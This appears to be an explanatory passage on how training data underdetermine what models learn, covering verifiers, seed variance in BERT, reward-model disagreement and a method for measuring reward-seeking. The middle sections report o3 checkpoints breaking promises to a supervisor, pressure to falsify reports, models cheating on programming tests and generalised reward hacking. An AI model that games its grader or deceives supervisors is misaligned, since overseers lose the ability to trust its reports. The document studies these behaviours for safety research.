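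This difficulty arises only when the demonstrator is wrong under some candidates. If the demonstrator is right under all of them, the candidates share an answer on essentially every prompt, so the learner needs no data.

### Picking out the correct answer

Giving k answers is useful only if someone or something can recognise a correct one. Joshi and colleagues mention proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify, programs that a developer can test, and drafts that a writing assistant's user can choose among. Their learner uses no such check during training, although one could help there too.

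*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much accuracy depends on the checker that chooses among several answers, using 32 answers from a small language model to each of 512 school mathematics problems. Individual answers were right 20.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.2 per cent with a perfect checker and 45.5 per cent with a majority vote. A checker that looked only at the format of the answer reached 21.3 per cent, hardly better than picking at random.

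Voting works less well when a prompt has many correct answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 per cent of a model's answers are valid but split evenly among four different ones, while the other 40 per cent are the same wrong answer. Each valid answer gets about 15 per cent of the votes, so the wrong one wins, and taking more samples makes this more likely. In this example, a perfect checker would find a valid answer among eight samples 99.9 per cent of the time. On 126 questions about causal graphs, the paper's symbolic checker chose a valid answer 42.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent each for voting, a learned reward model and a language model acting as judge. The checker applied the same test as the final grading, so the comparison shows how far the other methods fall short of perfect selection,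 but not how well a less reliable checker would do.

Reliable checkers are rare. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that even a test suite is finite and can pass a wrong program. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes such a checker by the probability τ that it accepts a correct answer and the probability f that it accepts a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, an accepted answer is correct with probability

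τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a model is right one time in ten, and a checker accepts correct answers with probability τ = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.1. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent. Drawing more samples makes the checker more likely to accept something, but half of what it accepts is still wrong. Reducing f to 0.01 raises the correct share to 91 per cent.

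Unlike the greedy learner, language models tend to produce their k answers by sampling the same policy k times. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how many demonstrations this requires. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the question for maximum likelihood, assuming that the demonstrator belongs to the policy class. With N samples, success depends on how often the model makes a demonstrated answer at least N times less likely than the demonstrator does. Maximum likelihood can make such cases rare even when the log-loss on whole answers is still large. In an experiment on graph problems, these cases became more common during training while the model's overall fit to the demonstrator kept improving.

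Repeated sampling fixes one of the two earlier failures of maximum likelihood. With the lists of ten and eleven answers, the chosen policy gives the correct y\* one time in ten, so 50 samples include it with probability 99.5 per cent, and a checker could pick it out. Sampling may not help with the strict r₀ and the permissive r₀₁, because maximum likelihood may choose a policy that answers 1 on every new prompt and therefore never produces a 0.

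## Trained networks that agree on the training answers and differ on new inputs

In the worst-case examples, an adversary chose among the functions that fit the data, but nobody deliberately chooses which one a real network learns. That depends on the starting weights, which usually come from pretraining; the random seed, which sets any new weights and the order of the examples; and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Researchers can't use the theorem that likelihood doesn't depend on unseen prompts to predict which function training will produce, but they can train the same network many times and compare the results.

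### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same dataset, MNLI. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

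On new sentence pairs from the same source, all the copies scored about the same. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. A model can learn this shortcut from MNLI, but the shortcut fails when word order or grammar matters. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50 per cent on these pairs.

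| Test pairs | An inference the model should reject | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | (mixed) | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot, so the pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The cook beside the guard saw the twins, so the twins saw the guard | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot, so the nurse thanked the pilot | 0% | 4% | 1% |

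A copy that scores 0 per cent on swapped sentences follows the shortcut every time, while one that scores 66 per cent has at least partly learned that word order matters. Their scores on ordinary pairs differ by at most 1.2 points, so the standard test can't distinguish them.

This failure differs from the one with the strict r₀ and the permissive r₀₁. Each sentence pair has one correct label, so the classical guarantee applies to new pairs from the same source, and the copies behave alike on those pairs. The guarantee doesn't cover HANS, whose sentences come from another distribution.

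McCoy and colleagues think the variation reflects many local minima, which are settings of the weights where no small change reduces the loss. The seed affects which one the optimiser reaches. Later work supports this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the copies relying on the shortcut and those using grammar lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so the seed seems to determine which of two distinct solutions the network learns.

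Whether copies of a network learn the same rule also depends on the architecture. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on an artificial training set that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule every time, but copies of other types split between the two.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) suggests that picking the trained copies with the top scores on held-out data often fails to find the better ones. Among 1,000 runs that fine-tuned the standard BERT on a small dataset of paraphrases, the 15 per cent with the best validation scores beat the average run by only 0.09 per cent on the test set. Validation and test scores were more closely related for a larger version of BERT.

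Seeds still matter for current models, at least when the training signal is weak. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same weights, on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model was asked to give itself a reward from 0 to 9. Half the runs used one wording of this request and half used another. Some of the trained models claimed human-like feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another said its draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a reward the model gives itself constrains it much less than correct answers would.

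### Reward models with different pretraining seeds

A network can also learn the correctness function itself. Developers often train a *reward model*, which scores answers, on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. These pairs carry more information than demonstrations because each includes a worse answer.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far such data determine the scores. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times from scratch, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each version with five further seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on held-out data was 71.4 per cent for summaries of Reddit posts, 69.2 per cent for helpful dialogue and 91.3 per cent for the factual accuracy of news summaries. The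 standard deviation across the 25 models was between 0.5 and 0.8 points.

The reward models disagreed much more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to choose answers. Given 16 candidates, two models with different pretraining seeds gave different answers the highest score more than half the time. This happened at every model size, for both Reddit summaries and dialogue. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, but they also scored each other's top answers too highly.

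Choosing the highest-scoring answer makes errors more likely to matter, because answers that the reward model overrates are more likely to be chosen. A correctness function that is too permissive in a few places does little harm until a search finds those places. Reinforcement learning is such a search, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. As training went on, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when the policy was allowed to move far from its starting point.

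Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models into an *ensemble* helped, and that the best ensembles combined models with different pretraining seeds. But sometimes all the members made the same mistake. Policies trained for good summaries wrote too much, those trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, and those trained as assistants overused stock formats.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since explained this mathematically. Independent errors average out as members are added, but if the members share a bias, the ensemble converges to the policy that is best under the biased average. Suppose each reward model overrates a long, empty answer by 0.5, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to about 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the bias of 0.5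 remains in both cases.

### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

A developer who trains a coding model with reinforcement learning usually relies on an automatic *grader*, which might run tests on the model's code. The developer wants the model to do what users ask, but a model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward earns the same reward whenever the grader rewards what users want. A verdict on the learner's own answer could settle which rule was true in the class with the candidate g, but verdicts don't help here because the grader issues them.

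Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the second strategy *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model can behave as intended for the wrong reason. For example, it might notice that it could hard-code the expected test results, but write proper code because it thinks a grader would probably catch the hard-coding.

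Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate the two strategies. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour follows. By a belief they mean information that affects what the model does, beyond what it can repeat when asked. The procedure has four steps:

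1. Pick a choice with two options, such as single or double quotation marks in code.
2. Have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts from an imaginary world. In this world, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotes and OpenAI's leadership wants single quotes.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
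4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses double quotes.

The *grader gap* is the difference between the two rates:

gap = rate(double, when the grader wants double and leadership single) − rate(double, when the grader wants single and leadership double).

The gap is positive if the model tends to follow the grader, negative if it tends to follow leadership, and 0 if neither preference affects it.

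Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models tend to treat such statements as a test. A model might even side with the user because it predicts that the evaluator will reward that. The second authority is necessary because, in early trials, models given documents that described only one authority inferred that the others agreed with it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership endorsed the law.

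The documents also never describe how AI models behave, because a model could imitate such descriptions. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it could increase or decrease a model's reward hacking.

#### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They tested three style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The four authorities form six pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint.

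The grader's advantage over each other authority, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, those gaps should also have grown. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python problems, but the results were mixed on two of the other main task sets.

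A later experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

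| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second task, in which the model comes under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The 9 per cent is as important as the 87, because a developer whose grader rewarded honesty would see a late checkpoint that nearly always keeps its promises and could easily conclude that it had learned to be honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives a more direct example. When a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones,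 the model answers 4.

#### How far to trust the measurement

To test their method on models with known inclinations, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

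For a second test, Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

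The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could also mean that the documents failed to instil the belief, and they had to revise their own documents many times before the method worked.

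Even a clear effect doesn't identify a single function. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible or more so, though their risks differ. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the view that o3 merely wants reward on its current task and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". The experiment shows that the model doesn't only serve the user, but it doesn't show why the model follows the grader.

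### Why varied training may favour the grader

Developers often respond to an unwanted shortcut by training on more varied tasks, so that the shortcut stops working, but this may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

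Suppose each environment has a habit that earns reward only there. Each habit starts with weight 1/10, and reward-seeking starts with weight one in a million. Each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward. After 20 rounds in one environment, that environment's habit and reward-seeking have both doubled 20 times, so the habit's weight is still 100,000 times larger. If the 20 rounds take place in 20 different environments, each habit doubles once, to 0.2, while reward-seeking doubles 20 times, to about 1.05, which is about five times the weight of any single habit.

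*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* instead emphasises the starting point, because strategies that are already common get more chances to earn reward and so tend to become more common.

Serving the user also works in every environment, so varied training should favour it too. As long as it earns the same reward as pleasing the grader, both strategies double the same number of times in this calculation, and whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. But if the grader's mistakes make pleasing it the only strategy that earns reward in one round out of 20, that strategy gains ten extra doublings over 200 rounds, a factor of about 1,000. By this reasoning, a developer who adds varied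 tasks but keeps an unreliable grader could make the problem worse.

### How much pretraining helps

A more optimistic view is that pretraining usually selects the intended function. A pretrained model has been trained on a lot of human writing, so it starts with concepts such as honesty and valid proof. A few examples may be enough to indicate which concept the developer means. A strange function like "answer 0 on exactly the sampled prompts" fits the data equally well, but nothing in the pretrained weights makes it easy to learn.

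Some recent experiments support this view. OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction, using realistic conversations about health, law, science and other subjects, and found signs that the good behaviour spread beyond the training data. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this with open models and only 100 training steps. In GPT-OSS-20B, the traits carried over to subjects outside the training data and to separate alignment tests, and survived prompts that pushed the model towards a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker in the other models, perhaps because the training data used were not good enough to improve newer models.

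In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied a case simple enough to inspect fully. They pretrained a network on chains of elementary symbol replacements, then trained it further with a reward only for correct final answers. The network then solved problems that were not in its training. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that this can happen when reinforcement learning selects among strategies the model encountered in pretraining and leads it to use different strategies for different problems.

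But pretraining can also make a model more likely to apply an unwanted function to new inputs. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After the same kind of fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models became more likely to use exploits they hadn't been trained on, while Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat.

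Good results on new tests are also limited evidence of which function a model has learned. A reward-seeking model can do well on an honesty test, as an honest one can, if it predicts that the grader will reward honesty. The tests of beneficial traits therefore show that the behaviour extends to new tests, but not which of the two functions produces it. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they can inspect each replacement the network makes as well as its final answer.

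Pretraining seems to remove many of the strange functions that the theory allows, but it can leave several natural ones. McCoy's 100 copies all started from the same pretrained weights, but the seed still determined how well they handled word order. Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to have concepts of both the user and the grader. If so, the model's familiarity with these concepts gives little reason to expect it to serve one rather than the other.

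### Checking where models disagree

These results suggest a practical check. If several functions fit the training answers, a developer can train several models and look for prompts on which they differ:

1. Train the models on the same answers with different seeds, and preferably from different pretrained models. Eisenstein and colleagues found more disagreement between pretraining runs than between fine-tuning runs.
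2. Collect unlabelled prompts that resemble those the model will face in use. Ordinary MNLI pairs would reveal little about swapped subjects and objects.
3. Measure how much the models disagree on each prompt.
4. Ask people, or a reliable checker, to label the prompts with the most disagreement, and add these labels to the training data.

When a prompt has many correct answers, as when it asks for a proof, it is better in step 3 to have every model judge every proof and look for proofs on which the judgements differ. Comparing the proofs' texts would raise false alarms, because two models may write different proofs that are both valid. The labels should then be verdicts on the disputed proofs, because further correct proofs can't expose a function that accepts all correct proofs and some incorrect ones.

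The BERT experiment indicates how many mistakes such a check could find. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 ordinary test pairs, and all were wrong on 526. Labelling the other 2,763 pairs, 28 per cent of the total, would reveal every mistake that at least one copy avoided. But an average copy made about 1,570 mistakes, and as many as a third of them could be among the 526 pairs that every copy got wrong.

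The check misses more when it uses fewer models. The average accuracies imply that five randomly chosen copies would disagree on at most about 65 per cent of the swapped sentences, which is enough to reveal the problem quickly. On the passive sentences, where the copies are right only 1 per cent of the time, they would disagree on at most about 5 per cent. A developer who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the answers on passive sentences more than those on swapped sentences, even though they are less accurate.

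The check could miss reward-seeking completely. If every model has learned to give the answers that the same grader rewards, the models will agree even when those answers aren't what the user wants. Labels from that grader would confirm the shared answer, so the labels have to come from someone who judges the answers by what the user wanted.
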